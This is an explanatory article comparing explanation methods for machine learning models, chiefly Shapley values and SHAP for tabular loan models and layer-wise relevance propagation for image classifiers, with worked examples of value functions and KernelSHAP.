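# Choosing explanation methods for tabular and image models: probabilistic approaches and relevance propagation

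## What a table row and an image give an explanation method to work with

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of trained machine learning models understandable to people. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) trace the abbreviation to 2004 in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Much of the field works on identifying which parts of a particular input were responsible for a model's output. Practitioners often choose a method by the type of data. They use probabilistic methods, such as Shapley values, for tables. For images, they use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a neural network's output back to the pixels.

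A loan application to a bank might have 12 named columns, including income, age, loan size and years in the current job. Data in rows and named columns is called tabular. An image classifier might instead receive a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the model receives 150,528 numbers.

### The two models

Suppose the bank uses a tree ensemble. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a single decision tree as a branching structure of tests. One node might test whether income is below 2,000 a month. Each answer leads to another test until the path ends at a leaf that holds an outcome. A tree ensemble runs many such trees, often hundreds, and adds up or averages their results. A person can follow one small tree from top to bottom, but not several hundred at once.

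The photograph goes to a neural network, which consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the products and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, slides small grids of weights (filters) across the picture, so a pattern triggers the same response wherever it appears. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers respond to larger shapes.

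For both models, the number to be explained is an output score. The bank's model produces one score, such as an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. An image classifier produces a score for each class it can recognise, so the user has to choose one to explain, such as the score for "dog".

A neural network also has a gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if an input changed slightly, such as a pixel becoming brighter. Early methods used the gradient as an explanation, but it can miss important pixels when the score saturates. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) tracks a network's output as an image fades in from a blank starting picture. The score for the correct class climbs early and then flattens, so at the finished image the gradient can be tiny even for pixels the network depends on heavily. The gradient is even less useful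 for tree ensembles, because their output changes in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

### What an explanation consists of

Some models need no separate explanation. Guidotti and colleagues list decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised examples, provided they stay small. For other models, people use post-hoc methods, which are applied after training. An explanation can be global, covering the model's logic as a whole, or local, covering a single decision. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, while a regulator examining the bank may want a global one, which a collection of local explanations does not necessarily provide.

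A post-hoc local explanation is usually an attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for how much it contributed to a prediction. A contribution is only meaningful relative to a point of comparison, called the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. The output is 0 at the baseline (0, 0), and changing either input alone to 1 leaves it at 0, so each input gets half the credit. The output is also 0 at the baseline (1, 0), but only the second input differs from that baseline, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, even though they differ for the same model and prediction.

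An attribution can still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model uses, and Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Back to the Baseline* that an explanation may be easy to understand without being accurate. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Most readers would be satisfied with an explanation that pointed to the animal's face, even though it would be false, and the correct explanation, which points to the snow, would look like a mistake.

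### The removal problem

The natural way to measure what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify 26 existing methods based on this idea and point out that most models need every feature in order to run. A network with 150,528 inputs, for example, cannot run on 150,527, so something must take the removed feature's place. The value function is the rule that determines the model's output when only some features are known.

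In the loan application, values from other applicants can replace a missing one. To remove the income, we draw the incomes of 100 past applicants, put each into the application while keeping the other 11 columns unchanged, and average the model's 100 scores. In an invented example, the application scores 0.42 with its real income and the average is 0.55, so the real income lowered the score by 0.13 compared with a typical income. The value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], where x_S holds the known values and X_rest holds values drawn from the data. This is a marginal expectation because X_rest is drawn without regard to x_S.

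This recipe can produce unrealistic inputs. If the applicant is a 19-year-old student, some of the incomes drawn from other applicants will belong to surgeons, and the model will have to score a student with a surgeon's salary. Such an input is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's output for it may mean little. The alternative is a conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which avoids these combinations by drawing the missing income only from applicants who share the known values. But with 11 known columns, the records may contain no matching applicant, so the conditional distribution needs its own model. Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which columns such as age and income are not.

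A fixed number takes less work than either and can be worse than both. One example, from the 2020 baselines article, is a medical model with a column for blood sugar. Zero is a convenient stand-in for "unknown", but a blood sugar of zero would be fatal, and a model that has learned the danger of low values will treat the zero as a sign of danger.

Borrowing values from other examples, as with the incomes, is unappealing for the photograph because a pixel copied from the same position in another picture is a stray dot of sky or carpet. Researchers have instead painted the region black or grey, blurred it, filled it with noise, or had a generative model invent something that fits the surroundings (inpainting). Each substitute has a known fault. A black baseline gives no credit to black pixels, even where they make up the object, because they do not differ from the baseline. Blurring leaves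 large shapes such as mountains visible, and Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove the feature.

Blacking out parts of an image also distorts the model's predictions and the explanations based on them. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, covered 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs and recorded the output of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. Its predictions shifted towards "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", labels that fit the black squares but not the original image. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were covered first, and with a quarter of the image covered they were largely unrelated to it. The team also ran LIME, a method that switches regions of an image on and off and fits a simple model to the results, with eight different fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions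 LIME ranked highest agreed across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls inpainting the most promising definition of a missing feature, but measurements by Picard and colleagues are less encouraging. They scored substitutes on how far they lower the network's class scores, a sign that information has gone, and how far they push the image away from what the network normally receives. None of the existing substitutes they tested, including inpainting, did well on both. One possible reason is that inpainting can put back what was hidden, since a convincing infill for a dog's hidden snout, based on the rest of the dog, is another snout. The team also built a substitute tailored to the network in question, which improved the trade-off.

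### Four differences between the row and the photograph

The row and the photograph differ in their inputs (how many there are, and whether each means anything alone), in whether a realistic replacement can be drawn, in whether the model has layers that can be inspected, and in how a person reads the result. Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed, and an exact calculation needs the value function for every subset of features. Twelve columns have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets. With 100 background applicants for each subset, that comes to at most 409,600 runs of the model, which is a modest amount of computation. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, which have more than a million subsets. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, even if the three colours of each count as one feature, and the number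 of subsets has more than 15,000 digits. Grouping the pixels into 196 square patches still leaves about 10⁵⁹ subsets, so any method that works by removing features has to sample a tiny fraction of them or exploit some structure in the model.

The inputs in the table are few, and each has a meaning of its own. Income means the same thing in every row, so a statement about it makes sense without mentioning the other inputs. The pixel in row 80, column 112 can be part of an eye in one photograph and part of a hedge in the next. Images usually have to be explained in terms of groups of neighbouring pixels, which either the method has to find or someone has to define beforehand.

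How well an explanation method can replace or remove part of an input depends on both the data and the model. In a table with closely related columns, changing one value can produce an unrealistic row, such as a student with a surgeon's salary. With images, part of the difficulty comes from the network. A convolutional network needs an unbroken picture because its filters slide across all of it. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set, so a patch can be left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were left out. Retraining a ResNet on pictures with half their patches removed also reduced the bias caused by missing patches, though the explanation then concerns the retrained network.

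LRP needs a model whose layers can be inspected. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, where they assume that the classifier splits into successive layers of computation. A convolutional network has this structure, and anyone who has its weights can inspect every intermediate number. A tree ensemble has branches and leaves, with no comparable layers between the columns and the score. But the data type is again only a rough guide, since a bank could use a neural network on its 12 columns, and an image classifier that runs on another company's servers may return only a score.

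The results are also presented differently. For the loan, the attribution is a short list, perhaps "income, −0.13; years in current job, +0.04", and a loan officer can check each entry against what the name means. For the image, the attribution has 150,528 numbers, too many to read as a list, so software draws it as a heatmap, with colours over the pixels. In one common scheme, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies to tissue images, red marks pixels that favour the class and blue marks pixels that count against it. Bach and colleagues wanted heatmaps to show an expert where in the image the evidence lay. But heatmaps show only location. A red patch over a dog's ear doesn't show whether the shape, colour or texture mattered, so readers must fill in the reason themselves and can easily find what they expected.

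### Two approaches that are not opposites

From here on, a probabilistic approach means one that treats missing features as random, expresses its reliability as a probability, or both. Shapley values computed over a data distribution are an example of the first. Examples of the second are a rule with a stated precision ("applications like this one are refused in 95% of cases") and a Bayesian model that reports how uncertain its estimates are.

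Relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons of the last layer before the output. It then divides each neuron's share (its relevance) among the neurons that fed it, and continues down to the pixels. The total relevance stays the same at every layer. The method does not require removing anything or using other photographs, which is a large part of its appeal for images, given the trouble with black squares. It still involves a comparison with a baseline, though, because Bach and colleagues interpret the pixel scores relative to the point where the classifier is undecided, at a score of zero.

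Probabilistic approaches deal with how to express absence or reliability, while relevance propagation deals with how to trace a score through a network. Sarpong and Commey list the value function and the conservation rule (the rule for what gets passed back through the layers) as two distinct choices in designing an attribution method. DeepSHAP, one of the methods they survey, involves both because it passes contributions back through a network's layers and averages over a distribution of baselines to approximate Shapley values. Neither approach is limited by definition to one kind of data. In their first paper on LRP, Bach and colleagues applied it to image classifiers that were not neural networks, and *What is relevant in a text document?* uses it to score the words of a text.

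## How surveys match explanation methods to data types

Many survey articles list explanation methods in a table with a column for data type, such as tabular data or images. An entry in that column can mean that the method can run on such data, that people often use it for such data, or that someone tested it and found it works better on such data than the alternatives.

A method's definition or a working program is enough to show that the method can run. A claim about its use needs a count of applications, and a claim that it works better needs a test against other methods on the same model and inputs. Matching Shapley values to tables and LRP to images requires more evidence, because it implies that SHAP, a family of algorithms that compute or estimate Shapley values for model predictions, works better than LRP on tables and worse on images. Checking this takes four measurements, one for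 each method on each kind of data.

### How the authors chose what to cover

Guidotti and colleagues organised their 2018 survey by problem: explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting how a model behaves, or building a model that needs no separate explanation. Some of the same researchers rebuilt the scheme around data types in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). Tables, images and text each have a section with its own list of methods and its own comparisons. The 2021 survey concentrates on work from 2018 onwards and on papers with usable, widely adopted code.

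Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI Methods*, introduce 17 methods to beginners, especially engineers and data scientists. They call these "a few selected methods" and do not report a systematic search. Schwalbe and Finzel built their taxonomy from more than 50 earlier surveys.

Other surveys focus on tabular data. Sahakyan and colleagues (2021) presented *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data* as the first survey devoted to it. They sorted the survey's references by the type of model, the approach to explaining it and the problem addressed. O'Brien Quinn and colleagues (2024) aimed to update that work in *Literature Review of Explainable Tabular Data Analysis*. They searched six databases for articles from 2021 to 2024, using phrases such as "survey" and "tabular data", and ended up with 128 articles. Only 12 of these contained the word "tabular",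 and only two of the 12 mentioned Sahakyan. They interpreted the yearly figures as a sign of slowly growing interest. But counting articles that contain "tabular" can miss relevant work, since a paper on credit scoring or patient records can be entirely about tables without using the word.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Tabular Data in Healthcare* (2026) is a more recent and narrower review, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It covers classification from tabular health data, the main format of electronic health records.

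### What can run where

Bodria and colleagues give the most detailed account of which methods can run on which data. They list 31 methods for tables, of which 23 are labelled for tables only and eight for any data. They list 21 methods for images, of which 12 are labelled for images only and nine for any data. SHAP, LIME and LRP appear in both lists, labelled for any data. Going by these lists, someone could choose LRP for the loan application and SHAP for the photograph.

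The labels are not entirely reliable, however. The tabular list describes LRP as model-agnostic (usable with any kind of model), while the image list correctly describes it as specific to certain models. As Holzinger and colleagues explain, LRP needs a network's structure, weights and activations (the numbers its neurons produce), so it cannot run directly on the bank's tree ensemble.

Other entries are odd too. One list labels CEM, which looks for the smallest set of features that must be present or absent for a given prediction, as suitable for any data, while the other labels it as suitable only for images. XRAI is labeled as suitable for any data, even though it divides an image into regions and ranks them. SmoothGrad is labeled as suitable only for images, but it averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which is also possible for tabular data when the model is a neural network.

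The two surveys also disagree about Anchors, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule and reports the rule's precision, the share of cases covered by the rule that get the same prediction. Bodria and colleagues list it for tables only. Holzinger and colleagues think it can handle tables, images and text, depending on how the user alters the input to test a rule, but they note that the Python package supports only tables and text. A list of the data types a method can run on may therefore describe either the method in principle or the available software. The package's limits do not fully explain Bodria and colleagues' tables-only label, because the package also handles text.

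TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, influences a class such as "zebra". The user collects pictures with and without stripes, trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the activations in one layer of the network, and then checks whether moving those activations towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. This procedure requires a neural network and examples of the concept, but not pixels. Holzinger and colleagues nevertheless write that TCAV does not apply to text or tables. The obstacle may be finding the examples. O'Brien Quinn and colleagues report that a research team in 2023 struggled to find public tabular datasets with both class labels and attributes tied to concepts. If so, TCAV's restriction to images could disappear once suitable data is available.

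### What people use, and the reasons they give

Neither Bodria and colleagues nor Holzinger and colleagues have a category called "probabilistic methods", so these methods are scattered across their lists. SHAP appears among methods that score features. Anchors appears among rule-based methods, as does Scalable-BRL, a Bayesian rule learner that searches for the list of rules with the highest probability given the data. All 16 rule-based methods in Bodria and colleagues' tabular list are labelled tables-only. This makes some sense, because a rule such as "income below 2,000 and age under 25" needs inputs that mean something by themselves.

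The surveys come closest to pairing tabular data with probabilistic methods in a remark about SHAP's value function. Holzinger and colleagues write, "Expected value is typically used for tabular data", and add that for other kinds of data researchers often set the hidden features to zero. They are describing a custom, and they do not count studies or explain how it arose.

The custom affects what an explanation means. Averaging over other people's incomes compares an applicant with typical applicants, while replacing her income with zero compares her with someone who earns nothing. Only averaging treats the missing value as random, so SHAP with zeroed pixels still produces Shapley values but doesn't use a probability distribution. The remark therefore links tables to the expected value, since SHAP itself is used for both tables and images.

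"Expected value" is also ambiguous. The formula in the survey is a conditional expectation, but Holzinger and colleagues warn that when features depend on each other, computing Shapley values involves evaluating the model in regions with little data, which is a fault of the marginal expectation. They then say that conditional versions exist only for tree-based models. Someone who learns the formula from the survey and then uses a SHAP package may well compute something else.

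Some of the reasons surveys give for Shapley values do fit tables well. The features' contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which is useful when a model sets a price and a customer wants to see what makes it up. Named columns also let people draw a diagram of what they know about cause and effect, which seems impractical for an image with 50,176 pixels. A variant called asymmetric Shapley values reveals features only in orders consistent with that diagram, so age can come before income because age affects income and not the other way round.

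Holzinger and colleagues also cite evidence against the match in the same survey. This research found that for many tabular datasets, a list of separate contributions may oversimplify the model because features act in combination. For example, a low income may matter only when the loan is large, which can't be expressed by a single number for income.

The main reason the surveys give for choosing LRP is its speed. They estimate that it takes roughly one backward pass, a single sweep through the network from the output to the input. The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with each extra feature, whereas LRP's depends on the size of the network, which is a major advantage for a photograph. The advantage hardly matters for a small table, since SHAP took no more than about three seconds per explanation in the tabular timings by Bodria and colleagues, but that is no reason to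 avoid LRP for small inputs.

The drawback of LRP is that its rules for distributing relevance depend on the type of layer, so a new architecture may need carefully adapted rules. Holzinger and colleagues say that LRP began with convolutional networks and bag-of-words models, which describe an input by the elements it contains and ignore their order. Researchers have since extended it to recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers, and have used it on text, brain recordings and weather data. Some have also rewritten other algorithms as neural networks so that LRP can be applied to them, including k-means clustering, which groups similar cases and suits numerical tables.

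Probabilistic methods have also moved from tabular data to images. Prediction difference analysis, presented in 2017 with demonstrations on everyday photographs and MRI brain scans, estimates a feature's relevance by averaging the model's output over possible values of that feature. This is much the same idea as drawing replacement incomes for the loan applicant.

O'Brien Quinn and colleagues report that people often use SHAP, LIME and other measures of feature importance for tabular data, and tend to highlight regions of the picture for images. They describe applications in credit, fraud detection and medicine but do not count them by method. Holzinger and colleagues chart the popularity of nine software libraries by their number of stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, but stars reflect interest in a library and do not show whether its users work with tables or images.

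| Method | Data types according to the surveys | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Any (Bodria and colleagues); often used on tables (O'Brien Quinn and colleagues) | Custom; contributions that add up; versions built for tree ensembles |
| LIME | Any (Bodria and colleagues); often used on tables (O'Brien Quinn and colleagues) | Needs only the model's outputs |
| Anchors | Tables (Bodria and colleagues); tables, images and text (Holzinger and colleagues) | Depends on how the user alters inputs; package lacks images |
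| Prediction difference analysis | Photographs and MRI scans (Holzinger and colleagues) | Original experiments |
| LRP | Any (Bodria and colleagues); images, text, brain recordings and weather data (Holzinger and colleagues) | About one backward pass; rules must suit the network |
| TCAV | Images (both surveys) | Needs a deep network and example pictures of each concept |

### Claims that a method works better

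Sahakyan and colleagues make the strongest claim, that many explanation methods are "not suitable for tabular data". They find this surprising, given how much finance, healthcare and criminal justice depend on tables. According to O'Brien Quinn and colleagues, the reason for the claim is that researchers developed many of these methods for images and audio, or for particular models. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, start from the same observation but say only that it is unclear how well such methods suit tables.

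The cautious version is easier to defend, because a method's origin does not determine where it works. Shapley values, for example, come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players, and were not designed specifically for tables or images. A better argument rests on the structure of the data. O'Brien Quinn and colleagues point out that pixels have a spatial arrangement, whereas the order of columns in a table carries no information. *A Two-Way Survey of Intrinsically Interpretable Deep Learning for Tabular Data* adds other distinguishing traits of tables, including mixed column types and sparse data. The lack of meaningful column order is a reason not to use methods such as XRAI on tables, because they rely on neighbouring inputs belonging together. It is a much weaker reason to avoid LRP, which follows the network's weights regardless of input order.

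O'Brien Quinn and colleagues also conclude that there is still a surprising lack of methods tailored to tables. This is hard to reconcile with the 23 tables-only methods that Bodria and colleagues listed three years earlier. Eight of the 23 are models or procedures that need no separate explanation step, and one can be used either way, but that still leaves 14 post-hoc methods. Several of those date from the 1990s or have no public code, so it may be more accurate to say that there is a lack of popular, well-maintained methods.

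Surveys contain fewer measurements than opinions. Bodria and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME, Anchors and LORE, another method that produces rules, on two public datasets about income and credit. SHAP was mostly more faithful than LIME. But the team left LRP out of the tabular tests, although they list it as able to handle tables, so the results don't show whether SHAP suits tables better than LRP does.

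Holzinger and colleagues call LRP "trustworthy" and "robust", and cite a comparison on CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with known answers for which parts of each scene matter. This test deserves more weight than a remark about common practice, but it compared explanations of neural networks on images and did not cover tabular data.

Some survey authors describe methods they helped invent. Wojciech Samek, one of LRP's inventors, co-wrote the survey by Holzinger and colleagues with Przemyslaw Biecek, who co-developed DALEX, the software behind another of the survey's 17 methods. Riccardo Guidotti helped develop LORE and co-wrote the survey that benchmarks it. Inventors' praise for their own methods is weaker evidence than a test run by people with no stake in the result, though inventors know the details well and the passage on LRP does mention its limited flexibility.

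O'Brien Quinn and colleagues find that, unlike computer vision, tabular research has no generally accepted datasets or procedures for evaluation. Researchers typically pick their own data and measures, which makes it hard to compare results even between two tabular studies, let alone between tabular and image studies.

### The model behind the data type

Explanation methods seem to suit particular data types partly because of the models people train on that data. O'Brien Quinn and colleagues cite research in which ensembles of decision trees outperformed deep learning on tabular data, and they describe such ensembles as common there. SHAP has versions built for trees, while LRP was designed for layered computations. Anyone surveying tabular applications will therefore find many uses of SHAP and few of LRP, even if LRP would work well on a neural network trained on the same data.

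*A Two-Way Survey* is about deep learning models for tables that are designed to be interpretable without a post-hoc method. A bank that switched from a tree model to an ordinary neural network could no longer use the tree-specific versions of SHAP, but it could use LRP on the same 12 columns.

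## Explaining a tabular prediction with Shapley values

A bank that keeps its tree ensemble can still explain individual decisions, commonly with Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for games with a shared payout. Here the players are the columns of the loan application, and the payout is the difference between the model's score for one applicant and its average score. Each column's Shapley value is its share of that difference. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named these shares SHAP values and showed that several existing methods, including LIME and LRP, produce explanations of the same additive form.

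Imagine revealing the applicant's columns one at a time and noting how far the expected score moves at each step. The step for income depends on which columns came before it, so the Shapley value averages that step over every possible order:

φⱼ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{j}} [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here N is the set of M features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v is the value function. The second bracket is the change in v when feature j is added to S. The first bracket is the share of the M! feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. With 12 columns, for example, one order in 1,980 starts with a given three columns, in any arrangement, followed by income.

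Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four axioms that single out this formula:

- Efficiency: Σφⱼ = v(N) − v(∅). The contributions add up to the whole gap between the applicant's score and the average.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {k}) for every S that contains neither feature, then φⱼ = φₖ. Features that always add the same amount get the same credit.
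- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0. A feature that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if v = a·v₁ + b·v₂, then φⱼ(v) = a·φⱼ(v₁) + b·φⱼ(v₂). The explanation of a sum of trees is the sum of the trees' explanations.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four conditions. But they are conditions on the value function v and involve the model only through v, which is the source of much of the argument over SHAP.

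### Setting up the calculation

The bank first has to decide which number to explain. Its model may output a probability of repayment, but many tree ensembles sum their trees' outputs in log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. Contributions computed in log-odds don't add up to a probability, so a loan officer can't read them as percentage points. Contributions to the probability are easier to read, but the fastest algorithms for trees rely on the explained output being a sum of the trees' outputs.

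The next choice is the background data, which supply the replacement values and set the average prediction used for comparison. If a refused applicant asks why other people got a loan and she didn't, approved applicants are a more natural background than all applicants. If the aim is to help her reapply, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a comparison case that shares the features she can't change, such as her age, so that only features within her control receive any credit or blame.

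When several columns are missing, their replacement values should all come from the same past applicant. Drawing each column separately also breaks the links among the missing columns, which can change even the starting average. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model f = x₁x₂ with two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing the columns separately gives 0.25.

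Then the bank picks a value function, usually the marginal expectation, the conditional expectation or a single fixed baseline. Many papers use other names for the first two. For example, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls them interventional and observational. The bank chooses the algorithm last because that choice depends on both the model and the value function.

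### One applicant and three answers

Suppose a bank's form asks two yes/no questions, whether the applicant has a permanent job and whether she owns her home. Among past applicants, 40% answered yes to both, 40% answered no to both, 10% had only the job, and 10% had only the home. Half of all applicants therefore have a permanent job, but among homeowners the share is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%.

The model returns 1 (approve) for anyone with a permanent job and 0 for everyone else. It does not use the answer about the home. The applicant has both, so her output is 1.

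The value function needs one number for each set of known answers:

| Known answers | Marginal expectation | Conditional expectation | Fixed baseline (no job, no home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Home | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for "home" accounts for the whole difference between the first two columns. The marginal expectation fills in the missing job answer from all past applicants, half of whom have a job, while the conditional expectation uses only homeowners, 80% of whom have a job.

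Two features can be added in two orders, so each order has weight ½. In each line below, the first bracket is the change in the prediction when the feature is added first, and the second is the change when it is added second.

- Marginal expectation: job = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5, and home = ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.
- Conditional expectation: job = ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.8)] = 0.35, and home = ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.15.
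- Fixed baseline: job = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, and home = ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

The first two pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between this applicant's output and the average. The third pair adds up to 1 because it compares this applicant with someone the model refuses. The choice of background data matters just as much. If the bank had used only approved applicants, all of whom have a job, the average would be 1 and both features would get zero, since nothing would distinguish this applicant from the comparison group.

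All three answers follow correctly from the formula, but they differ on whether owning a home contributed to the decision of a model that does not use home ownership.

### Following the model or following the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. Because it is hard to compute, they assumed that the features are independent and used the marginal expectation instead. Users of their method therefore often got approximations of the SHAP values as defined.

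Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal expectation, originally used as an approximation, should replace the conditional expectation in the definition. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so we measure an input's effect by setting its value and observing the output. Setting the home ownership input to "yes" doesn't change the employment input, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution. In the notation of causal inference, E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], and the right-hand side is the marginal expectation. The argument doesn't require knowing whether jobs lead to home ownership in the world, because it concerns only the model's inputs.

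Their own example uses the same model with two features that always match. The conditional expectation then gives each feature 0.25, so an unused feature gets as much credit as the only one the model uses.

Sundararajan and Najmi arrive at a similar complaint through the axioms. The model ignores home ownership, but home ownership is not a dummy in the game, because v(home) − v(none) = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The dummy axiom still holds for v, but a user who reads it as a guarantee about the model will be misled and may wrongly conclude that a fair model uses a forbidden column. They also found the problem in a linear model trained on records of diabetes patients, which used only three of the ten features. Shapley values based on the conditional expectation were non-zero for the other seven. They prefer a single baseline, for which they use two extra axioms to prove a uniqueness result about the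 model itself.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend the conditional expectation. Their main objection to the marginal expectation is that it relies on off-distribution inputs. To test how much this matters, they generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases all 20 features agreed up to some noise, and in the other 1% the first five broke the pattern. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly and checked whether the five largest Shapley values fell on the first five features. With the marginal expectation, a quarter of the explanations failed this check at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. The conditional expectation did far better. The marginal calculation had mixed values from different cases and so created new outliers.

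This is strong evidence that mixed rows can spoil an explanation. But the team judged correctness by how it had generated the data, a standard that suits someone who wants to know what is unusual about the case more than someone who wants to know how the program computes its score.

A second experiment used census records and two neural networks that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. The team had trained the second network to avoid depending on sex, but the two gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the people. The marginal values for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional values were similar for both. Frye and colleagues see the zero as a failure, because two models that treat people almost identically should have almost identical explanations. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is correct, since the second network no longer responds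 to the sex column. I think both are right. A marginal value of zero can show that a model doesn't use a column, but the model may still treat men and women differently because other columns can carry the same information.

Frye and colleagues also trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) to predict LSD use from data on whether people had taken ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten columns and measured how much accuracy each column added on average. The original forest's conditional values agreed with these measurements. Conditional values can therefore show which columns carry information about the outcome, whether or not the model uses them directly.

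In 2019, Aas, Jullum and Løland worked on better approximations of the conditional expectation. Janzing and colleagues consider this kind of improvement a mistake and cite that work as an example. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither the conditional nor the marginal expectation is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants the attributions to be true to the model or to the data.

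This seems the right approach for the bank. A refused applicant who wants to know whether buying a home would have helped needs the marginal value, which is zero. The conditional value of 0.15 is useful to an auditor checking whether approvals are associated with home ownership. I'd use the marginal expectation by default for individual loan decisions, since the usual question is how the model used the information on the form. The bank should still state in its report to the applicant which expectation it used. Sarpong and Commey's survey includes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices.

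### What a causal order changes

Asymmetric Shapley values, as described in the survey by Holzinger and colleagues, use only the orders that agree with a causal diagram. Suppose people buy homes because they have permanent jobs. The job must then come first, so only one order remains. With the conditional expectation, the job gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the home gets 1 − 1 = 0. If the causation ran the other way, the home would come first and get 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the job would get 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

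With the marginal expectation, both orders give 0.5 and 0, so the diagram makes no difference here. It can make a difference with either value function when a model combines features, because the first feature added may have little effect until the second is added.

The job-first answer matches the marginal one only because this model uses the cause and ignores the effect, so the match doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose a second model approves homeowners and ignores jobs. With the job first, the conditional expectation gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to the job and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 to the home, so the column the model never uses gets the larger share. This helps an auditor who wants to trace a decision back to its social causes, but it would badly mislead a programmer looking for a faulty input.

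Asymmetric Shapley values give up the symmetry axiom, which requires that features playing identical roles receive equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi show what can happen without it, using a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the prediction being explained but almost always 0 in the data. Averaging over all orders gives each feature a third of the credit, while a single fixed order gives nearly all of it to whichever feature comes last. They built this example to refute Lundberg and Lee's claim that symmetry follows from the other properties of SHAP values. With asymmetric values, the causal diagram has to justify unequal credit, and the bank usually can't tell from its records whether the diagram is right.

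### Computing the values

Exact enumeration computes the value of each of the 2ᴹ feature subsets and then applies the Shapley formula. When the data has too many features for this, the bank needs an approximation or an algorithm that exploits the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a linear regression. It codes each subset as a row of ones (known features) and zeros (missing features), and looks for the numbers φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M that best reproduce v(S) as φ₀ plus the φ values of the known features. Each subset counts in proportion to

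π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With 12 columns, a subset with one or 11 known features has a weight of about 0.083, and a subset with six has about 0.0003. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the regression has to match those two exactly.

In the job and home example, the two exact conditions are φ₀ = 0.5 and φ₀ + φ_job + φ_home = 1, so φ_home = 0.5 − φ_job. The two single-feature subsets have equal weight, so with the conditional values the regression minimises (0.5 − φ_job)² + (0.2 − φ_job)². This gives φ_job = 0.35, halfway between 0.5 and 0.2, which is the same value as before.

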